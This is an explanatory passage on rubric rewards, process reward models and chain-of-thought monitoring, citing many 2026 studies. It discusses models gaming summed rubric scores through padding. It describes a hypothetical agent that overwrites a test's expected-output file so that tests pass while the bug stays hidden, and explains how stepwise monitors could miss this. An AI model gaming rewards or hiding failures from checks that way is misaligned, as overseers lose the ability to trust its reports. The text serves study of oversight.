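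Suppose one answer applies the formula, quotes the patient's figures, warns about the risks and then prescribes all 780 units, while another says only "about 150".

| Criterion | Weight | Prescribes 780 | "About 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | no | no |
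| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that severe acidosis calls for caution | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.36** |

The answer that prescribes five times the recommended dose gets the higher reward. The order would reverse only if the criterion for the right dose counted for more than twice as much.

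*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model with 4 billion parameters that was trained on summed rubric scores, using medical rubrics of mostly 20 to 30 items. Training raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which the paper calls coverage, from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

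The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming something on the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore get a higher reward by dropping that advice and mentioning one more checklist item.

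Training on summed scores doesn't have this effect in every domain. On a set of more general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

Compensation is mostly a weighting problem, since the right decision counts for too little against everything else. But one of the failures is a simple configural one, because it depends on where the advice appears. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. It is as true there as in the first line, but less useful to a frightened parent. A criterion that checks only whether the answer mentions 911 will overvalue advice that comes this late.

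### Groups of criteria that must all hold

One repair is to sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up 30% of the reward. If their scores are summed, meeting any one of them adds 0.10. If they are grouped so that the answer earns the 0.30 only by meeting all three, meeting one adds, on average, 0.30 times the chance that the answer also meets the other two. If the answer has a 20% chance of meeting one of those and an independent 90% chance of meeting the other, meeting the third adds 0.054. If both chances are 90%, it adds 0.243. A model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion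 until it can also meet the hard one in the same group.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this repair without changing a word of the criteria, and compares it with several others.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
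| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum. Shortening the answers recovered about one point, and tripling the weight of critical criteria recovered nothing. Training on the holistic score did slightly better than grouping. Its answers were only about 9% shorter than those from training on the sum, so brevity can't explain much of its advantage here. KMed-31B's developers, by contrast, found a large difference in length.

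ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. Removing most of these clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points. The judge gives one verdict per paragraph, so ProRubric works like a holistic grader within each group and sums the verdicts only across groups. Merging everything into a single group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage. It also gave every answer to a prompt the same reward about two-thirds of the time, which left the model nothing to learn from in those cases.

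Strict grouping doesn't seem essential, since a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as ProRubric. The added criterion in the table recovered almost as much as grouping did, which weakens the case against summing scores. It covers whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, and it carries as much weight as an average group. Adding a missing quality to the rubric can evidently work about as well as changing the formula. However, this criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so the comparison favors it.

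None of the repairs in the table restored the model's starting score. They also helped less in science, where grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points and ProRubric recovered 7.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an AI judge, gave all of these scores. It scored 0.62 on HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

Grouping captures one kind of interaction, in which a consideration earns credit only if others are present. Like any product of scores, it can't handle a consideration that supports a conclusion in one context and counts against it in another. A failure clause could handle this, for example by voiding a group if the answer treats a normal carbon dioxide reading as reassuring in a severe asthma attack, but only if someone thought to write the clause.

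### Essential criteria as gates

A gate lets a few essential criteria control the entire reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu and colleagues set the weighted sum to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, they leave the sum unchanged.

In the bicarbonate example, a gate would cut the reward for prescribing 780 units from 0.55 to zero. It would also give zero to "about 150", which the sum already undervalued, because the rubric also marks the formula as essential. A physician who knows the safe starting dose might never write the formula down. Gates make it more important to choose the essential criteria well, and an expert's shortcuts are easy to overlook when choosing them.

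Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams. Compared with a reward that only checked the final answer, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 with three different sets of training data. The method also changed how the judge checked criteria and rescaled their scores, so these gains don't measure the effect of the gate alone. They are evidence that a detailed reward with priorities can work, but they have little bearing on configural value.

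### Unequal gains between criteria

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because some judges return a degree of confidence that the answer meets a criterion and are more decisive about some criteria than others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the average score the judge gives when an answer actually meets the criterion and the average when it doesn't.

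Suppose the gain is 20 for "uses headings" and 5 for each of two criteria about the argument. An answer that only uses headings gains 20 points and one that meets both argument criteria gains 10, so the worse answer ranks higher. Fan's group tried the obvious correction, dividing each score by its criterion's gain. They had the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, but the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

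This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. In the example, a random five-point error on a criterion about the argument would become as large as the difference between meeting that criterion and missing it. The same error on the headings criterion would be only a quarter of that difference.

Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores. For each group of answers, they split the scores into a low and a high cluster, find the median of each, and move any score below the lower median or above the higher one to that median. This raised the shares in perfect order to 77.2% and 16.1%. Replacing the Mistral-7B judge with a better one, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, raising the shares to 84.9% and 37.0% without clipping. Clipping also helped in training. A model that started at 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, reached 45.8 with the raw scores as its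 reward and 52.2 with the clipped ones.

The ranking experiments are only about weighting. They count the answer that meets more criteria as better, so they couldn't detect a judge that missed the value of a combination.

### The case against a single score

A developer who switches to holistic rewards can no longer see which criteria an answer failed. A single score also leaves more room for style to influence the judge. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on people's overall preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

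The paper's results suggest that a holistic judge needs a list of criteria. One model was trained on overall scores from a judge that saw no criteria, and it reached 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. Another was trained on overall scores from a judge that saw criteria written from reference answers, and it reached 35.9%. HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours the second model, but a 12-point gap is hard to dismiss.

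Letting the judge see the criteria doesn't prevent overoptimisation, in which a model learns to raise the judge's score at the expense of what the score should measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model trained on one holistic score still wrote more than three times as much as the untrained model and scored 17 points lower on appropriateness.

Overall impressions also depend on the judge. In the same paper, two AI judges compared science answers from the untrained model and the model trained on summed scores, without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained model in 15, with no consistent preference in the rest. A developer who used one judge as a reward would train toward a different kind of answer than a developer who used the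 other, and the preferences alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

Separate criteria helped to explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for the trained model's answers. When it judged repetition and unnecessary material on their own, it passed almost none of the trained model's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's. It had detected the padding but gave more weight to the extra completeness. A developer who trains on a holistic score can still check what the model has learned against a separate list of criteria kept out of training.

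## Rewarding reasoning one step at a time

When a model is trained on one grade per answer, the grade doesn't identify which part of its reasoning earned it. Process supervision also trains the model on scores for individual steps, usually produced by a process reward model. The method was developed in mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a solution and people can mostly agree on which line is wrong.

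### From step labels to a score for the solution

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the score for step $t$ as

$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $x_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier steps and $x_t$ is the step itself. An outcome reward model instead reads the finished solution and gives one number, its estimate that the final answer is right.

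In the best-known experiment, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people supplied about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to mathematics problems. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could also mark it neutral, for example if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. They stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

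To test the result, they had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest for each problem. The process reward model multiplied its step scores to estimate the chance that every step was right. Its picks had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, gives 72.4% for the outcome reward model. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9% for the process reward model and 63.8% for the outcome reward model. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

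The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results. But the researchers never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment shows that step scores help to choose between finished solutions but doesn't test them as a reward for training.

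Human labels are expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. The label therefore reflects how often the model succeeds from that step rather than a human's judgment of the step itself.

Step scores have remained better for choosing between solutions. They did better in all nine comparisons that Liu and colleagues list, by 0.7 to 10 percentage points, although the largest gaps also reflect different search methods. Step scores are less clearly useful as a training reward. Outcome rewards alone often work well, and a model can exploit step scores by padding its solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. In one experiment that the survey describes, training on step scores alone collapsed, and multiplying them by the outcome reward brought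 only small, inconsistent gains.

Outcome rewards may do well partly because they already give some credit to steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO, a widely used method that rewards answers for beating their group's average, gives such credit. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem. Two share one opening and earn 0 and 1, while the other two share a different opening and both earn 1. The average is 0.75, so the first opening receives −0.75 from one solution and +0.25 from the other, a total of −0.5. The second receives +0.5. Training therefore favours the second opening, even though no one scored the openings separately. This works only up to the point where the solutions stop matching word for word.

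### What a step score can mean

Suppose a model has to split 8,051 into two factors and writes:

> 1. 8,051 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.
> 2. Perhaps 8,051 is a square, 90².
> 3. No, 90² is 8,100, which is 49 too many. But 49 is 7².
> 4. So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

The model abandons the approach in step 1, and its guess in step 2 is wrong. A score could measure whether a step is correct, whether it raises the chance of success, or whether it fits a plan, which here is to look for a difference of two squares. To estimate the chance of success, another model finishes the solution 20 times from each point. Starting from the problem alone, it succeeds 8 times out of 20. The table's figures for the chance of success are invented.

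| Step | Correct? | Successes in 20 attempts | Fits the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7 | No |
| 2 | No | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 19 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 20 | Yes |

If the score measures correctness, step 1 gets full marks and step 2 gets none. Multiplying the scores then gives the whole solution zero, even though the wrong guess in step 2 led to the right answer. If the score measures how much a step raises the chance of success, step 2 scores highest and step 1 scores slightly below zero.

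The last two columns also depend on two choices outside the solution, the model and the plan. A weaker model might never notice that 49 is a square, and would then succeed less often after step 2. If the plan were to try the primes in order, step 1 would fit it but step 2 would not. That plan would also work, but slowly, since 83 is the 23rd prime.

A developer can easily mistake a prediction of the final reward for a judgment of the reasoning so far. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a model to predict, at every word, the reward that the finished response will get. When a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but puts 10 where 8 belongs, the score drops sharply, then partly recovers as the later numbers come out right. The expected reward rises even though the error is still there. Nikulkov warns that such a score captures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic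 prefix quality".

The distinction matters most for agents, which act in several steps and often have to experiment to find out what works. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut in such tasks, so developers have to estimate it from the outcome. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a column called "dataset" and gets an error because the file has no such column. The error is useful because the agent can now look up the real column names. But general process reward models often gave such steps low scores, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

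Qiu and colleagues built a scorer, DataPRM, that gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can recover from, and 0 for one it can't. It can also run code to check a step. When it chose among 16 attempts at each data-analysis task, 40.9% of its choices were right, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 29.1% for a mathematics scorer 18 times its size. The half marks contributed little to this result, since a version without them that could also run code reached 39.8%.

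### What the scorer hasn't read yet

Most process reward models read the problem and the earlier steps, so they are less atomic than a checker that scores each claim alone. Such a model could grade the first asthma note well, because it would read that the patient is breathing 30 times a minute before scoring the normal carbon dioxide reading, and could learn that this combination is alarming. If the note gave the reading first and the problem didn't mention the breathing rate, the model would score the reading without the information that makes it alarming.

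The scorer also can't revise an early score after reading what follows. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) found that changing the later part of solutions left the scores for earlier steps unchanged. In the factoring example, the scorer has to grade the guess about 90² before seeing the next line correct and use it.

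Scoring steps in this way can also overvalue a solution. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a model that had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The rest of the argument was orderly, and the solution's process score was 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong solutions to the same problem. A better scorer should have rejected the assumption when it appeared, so the failure isn't entirely due to scoring steps in order.

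### Judging steps in the light of the whole

The simplest remedy is to wait until the solution is finished. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, do this for agents that repair software. A model writes a rubric for each bug, covering such things as which files are relevant and whether the agent finds the fault, edits the code and then checks the result. A scorer reads the completed run and returns a weighted sum $s$ between 0 and 1. The training reward is

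$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the repair fails its tests} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, a failed run can earn at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7.

The scorer still adds up separate criteria, but it can judge a false start in light of what followed. An engineer's unexpected repair in a file the rubric doesn't mention would lose points, but never enough to rank below a failed run. Han and colleagues also use the same scorer to choose the agent's next action during a run, so it again has to judge unfinished work.

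Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keep the step scores but limit how much they can reward a wrong answer. Their method, PROGRS, takes each wrong solution's process score and subtracts the average for all wrong solutions to the same problem. The solution that gave 0.75 therefore keeps a bonus of only 0.093. Right solutions keep their full process score on top of the outcome reward. The method therefore uses one fact about the whole solution, whether its answer is right, which is easy to check when training on mathematics.

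PROGRS also has a "coherence" term. It takes steps in groups of three, finds the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and gives the group

$$\mu\left(0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-2\sigma/\mu}\right)$$

A group of three steps that each score 0.67 also scores 0.67. If the steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, as they might when a model makes a wrong guess and corrects it, the mean is still 0.67 but the group scores 0.42. The term measures how steady the scores are, not whether the steps fit together. It could penalize useful exploration, and it barely lowered the score of the wrong solution above, whose step scores were steady.

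A small model trained with PROGRS on eight solutions per problem scored 74.9% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 69.7% for a model trained on outcomes alone with 16 solutions per problem. This supports combining step scores with outcomes, but doesn't show how much the coherence term contributed.

#### Tracking premises

Another approach is to record which earlier steps each step relies on. In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues had language models link each step of a mathematics solution to its premises, then checked the step against those premises alone. Even open models found about 90% of the premises, and checking steps this way made error detection 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. The method also distinguishes a step that contains a mistake from one that reasons correctly from an earlier mistake.

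In the factoring example, step 4 relies on step 3, and neither relies on the guess in step 2 being true. A grader that tracked which steps rely on which could accept 83 × 97 and ignore the guess. For the asthma note, it would check whether the breathing rate, the carbon dioxide reading and the tiring muscles *together* justify calling intensive care. But this saves no work when a conclusion depends on everything in the case, because the premises are then the whole text.

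### The case for finer credit

Grading only whole solutions also has a drawback, because it gives good and bad steps the same reward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a judge check every step in about 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. The judge marked 18.2% of steps as wrong in solutions that reached the right answer, and 49.9% as right in solutions that reached the wrong one.

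The counts behind these percentages also show the risk in relying on step verdicts. Of 388 solutions with the right answer, 194 contained at least one step that the judge marked wrong, so a grader that rejected every solution with a wrong step would have rejected half of them. Some of those answers were probably lucky, but in other cases the model may have noticed a mistake and fixed it. Among the 212 solutions whose steps all passed, 18 had the wrong answer. Either the judge missed an error in those, or the steps were sound but didn't answer the question.

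Xie and colleagues give the judge the whole solution and a rubric. The judge decides which criteria apply and assigns each to one step, and only the words of that step receive the credit or penalty. A separate reward covers the final answer. So a judge can read the whole solution and still reward each step separately.

This method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with training on one summed rubric score per solution. On a hard competition test, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The share in which the model kept rechecking itself without settling fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. The method also changes how the rubric reward combines with the outcome reward, so finer-grained credit may not explain the whole gain.

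This method can misjudge solutions that take an unusual route. Training judges step 3 by comparing its rubric score with the scores of step 3 in other solutions to the same problem, even if those steps do different things. If a solution spends its first two steps exploring, training could compare its third step with another solution's final calculation.

### Medical reasoning

Steps are harder to separate in medicine because a finding can matter for several decisions and its meaning may depend on other findings. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines steps by the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. At each turn, the model reasons and then either searches for more evidence or answers. A judge scores the turn on the criteria for the stages it involves.

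The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions, for models of two sizes.

| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer and one process score per run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Answer and a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Step scores thus helped the models reach right answers, not just satisfy the rubric. The advantage over answer-only training was smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points, for models that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Zhang and colleagues say a single process score did poorly because it can penalize an early search for a mistake in a later step.

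The stages were not independent, however, because a model that searches badly has less evidence to appraise. When the researchers removed the criteria for acquiring evidence from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reward, its scores fell by 8.3 points for acquiring evidence and 5.9 points for appraising it.

Zhang and colleagues define the judge's input as the current turn, the evidence just retrieved and the criteria. That is less context than a mathematics scorer gets, but a turn can contain a whole chain of reasoning. In one example, a 12-year-old has four numb patches of skin from leprosy. The trained model applied the rule that the more severe form starts at six patches and chose the two-drug treatment for the milder form. The untrained model did not use the number and chose three drugs. The patch count determines which treatment evidence applies, so using it is a small piece of configural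 reasoning that the criteria can reward. However, the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms since 2018, so a step can apply the retrieved evidence well and still give outdated advice.

FaithMed's selection process could remove or rewrite criteria that cover rarer combinations. Clinicians helped design 26 criteria, and an automatic procedure reduced them to 15. It removed any criterion that model answers met less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, and rewrote those that seldom applied. A criterion such as "recognises that a normal reading is a danger sign here" applies to few patients, and few answers might meet it. A medical expert reviewed the final list but would have had to restore such a criterion if the procedure had removed it.

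Other medical process reward models define the step score differently. Med-PRM, by Jaehoon Yun and colleagues (2025), checks each step against retrieved medical documents. It could catch the danger in the asthma note if it retrieved guidance on severe attacks, but if it retrieved a general table of normal values instead, it would pass the carbon dioxide reading as healthy. MedS³, by Shuyang Jiang and colleagues, learns from a search that records which continuations reach the right answer. If the right answer is to call intensive care, a step noting that the muscles are tiring should make that answer more likely and earn a high score, even if nobody has written down the rule.

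Labels based on success can therefore capture a combination that no rubric lists, but they need reliable outcomes. Exam questions come with an answer key, but a real patient may recover despite a bad decision, and nobody can rerun the case 20 times from the same point.

### Factored cognition

Step-by-step grading is related to the more ambitious hypothesis of factored cognition. It holds that people or models can do complex reasoning in small, largely independent pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. If so, they should also be able to check reasoning in pieces. Paul Christiano developed much of the underlying theory, and the research organisation Ought named and tested the hypothesis.

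Supporters value this approach mainly as a way to oversee AI systems. A system may produce an argument too long or difficult for anyone to judge as a whole, but people might still be able to check each part. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued in 2022 that supervising the process also reduces a system's incentive to game its results, and that it can work for long-range plans, whose outcomes come too late to learn from.

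The hypothesis holds in at least one field, formal mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean tests every inference by fixed rules, and if every inference passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions. This works because a formal proof states everything each inference depends on, while ordinary arguments leave much of that out.

In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tried the idea on short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the arguments for false claims, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. The researchers called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

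OpenAI tested a related method on whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each piece of work without reading the book. Readers who knew the book gave the final summary six out of seven only 5% of the time, while human summaries averaged about six. The model's summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. A person or model summarising an early chapter can't know which details, such as a lost glove, will matter later in the book.

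Ought had more success in 2023 with questions about research papers. Justin Reppert and colleagues repeatedly found where a decomposed method failed and improved that part. This raised its accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had followed their treatment. Such questions are well suited to being split up because their answers usually lie in a few passages.

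An argument can also be hard to check because nobody can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in 2020 in debates about physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of plausible steps, and the honest opponent might know the conclusion was false but be unable to say which step was wrong.

The objection from tacit expertise goes further, because on this view the pieces aren't always available. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If a chess master feels that a pawn should be provoked but can't say why, there are no steps to check. Asking the master for steps may produce a tidy explanation that had nothing to do with the choice.

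A supporter can answer that the check doesn't have to follow the expert's own thinking. A chess engine can test a move by working through the possible replies one at a time, and these small steps can together justify a move that nobody can explain. This argument is convincing for chess because the rules determine what can happen next. A physician who senses that a patient is about to get worse has no such set of possibilities to work through. Her impression can still be one item in a larger check, as in the Wells score, but the impression itself goes unchecked.

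## Monitoring chains of thought step by step or as a whole

A developer can also read a model's reasoning without rewarding it, to catch mistakes or misconduct before they do harm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught a recent hacking incident involving its AI agents if the monitor had been running.

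The reader is usually another model. It may have to predict something about the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on a test, or work out which steps the model took or what influenced its answer. How much text it reads at a time can change the verdict. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that miscalculates tax, and the agent writes:

> 1. The test compares the program's output with a saved file of expected results.
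> 2. The output differs from the file on 14 lines.
> 3. Update the saved file to match the current output.
> 4. All tests pass.

Each step is routine, since programmers update such files whenever they change a program's output on purpose, but here the update hides the bug that the agent was supposed to fix. A monitor that scores how suspicious each step is and raises an alarm only if one score is high could easily miss this. It could also raise a false alarm at "I could just overwrite the expected results" if it hadn't yet read the next line, "but that would only hide the bug." Showing the monitor the task along with each step would help it catch the harmful update but wouldn't prevent the false alarm.

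All the agent's factual statements are true, so a monitor that checked only for errors would find nothing wrong. An honest model can also make many errors, so checking for errors is different from checking for bad intent. But errors are much easier to study, because models rarely misbehave on demand and misbehaviour that researchers plant may not resemble what models do on their own. Most direct evidence on how monitors read chains of thought therefore comes from ordinary mistakes, and it applies to misconduct only by analogy.

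### Eight monitors and 237 physics solutions

The most useful comparison is in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). Three leading models wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, first made a false claim. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step.

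Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

Eight models then acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions. In the main condition, a monitor read the problem and the whole solution, then reported whether the solution contained an error and where the first one was. In the stepwise condition, the monitor judged each step after seeing the solution only up to that step, much as most process reward models do. A solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. In a third condition, the monitor read the whole solution and was also given the correct final answer.

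Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Average of eight monitors | One step at a time | Whole solution | Whole solution and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 42.2% | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| First error located exactly | 19.6% | 26.1% | 37.9% |

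Monitors did slightly better when they read the whole solution than when they read one step at a time. The gap in balanced accuracy was 0.023, much smaller than the differences between monitors. When they read the whole solution, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.844 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

The gap in locating the error is larger, but it was often unclear which step was the first false one. When the physicists and the AI debate each identified a first false step, the two steps matched only 51.4% of the time.

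The stepwise condition also changed several things at once, which confounds the comparison. It hid the later steps, so a monitor could mistake an approach the model later abandoned for an error, even though the labelling rules allowed such attempts.

The stepwise monitor also had to judge every step separately, and each judgment was another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag 26% of sound ten-step solutions and 46% of sound twenty-step ones. Yeadon and colleagues warn that this could make stepwise monitoring unworkable with a weak monitor. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions when it read them step by step.

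But the same monitor flagged 92% of the sound solutions when it read them whole. Fable 5 passed 96 to 97% of them whether it read them whole or step by step. The averages in the table imply that the eight monitors together flagged about 35% of sound solutions with either method, so nearly all the loss in balanced accuracy came from missed errors. One possible reason is that the stepwise instructions told the monitor to assume that earlier steps had already been checked. A monitor that missed the first false step would have had less reason to object to the steps that followed from it.

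### Judging the argument by its answer

Readers of whole solutions may also have done better because they could see the final answer. An implausible answer suggests an earlier mistake, even if the reader can't find it.

The correct answer can be a strong clue of this kind. When monitors had it, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions than when they read the solution alone. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, though the uncertainty runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. A rule that ignored the reasoning and compared the solution's answer with the correct one would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888, compared with the monitors' average of 0.796.

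Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and, without changing the solutions, told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the correct answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact error without help. It now passed the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when it had the correct answer.

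In the reverse test, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and presented a wrong answer to each as the correct one. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in a step before the conclusion, so it was rejecting reasoning it would otherwise have accepted, not just noting that the answers differed.

This looks like a halo effect, in which the answer influences how the monitors read every step. Better monitors were also susceptible. With the false answers, Fable 5's flag rate on the wrong solutions fell from 83% to 19%.

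However, it is reasonable to rely on an answer one has been told is correct. When the monitors read the solution alone, they had only a conclusion that nobody had vouched for, and the experiment doesn't show that they defer to such a conclusion in the same way. The danger is greater for developers who test monitors on benchmarks with an answer key. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty official answer.

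None of this tests configural reasoning directly. The monitors were looking for the first false step, so the study had no category for a solution whose steps are all true but together don't justify its conclusion. Even among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the argument behind the answer failed in only two. In one, the model had to say how fitting a mute to a violin changes a resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

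A monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts can't wait for the conclusion, but it could reread everything written so far at each step and revise its earlier verdicts. Such a monitor might catch the tax agent at step 3 and let an idea pass once the agent had rejected it. It would still make repeated decisions, so its alarm threshold would have to account for the length of the task.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

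Both ways of reading assume that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but sometimes the model seems to have reached the answer before writing most of the text.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to the right answer, and treated the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems.

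The researchers recorded about 168,000 mismatches, some of which fell into more than one category. In 58.0% of these mismatches, the internal signal had largely stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of steps that were purely of this kind, the accuracy of the final answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

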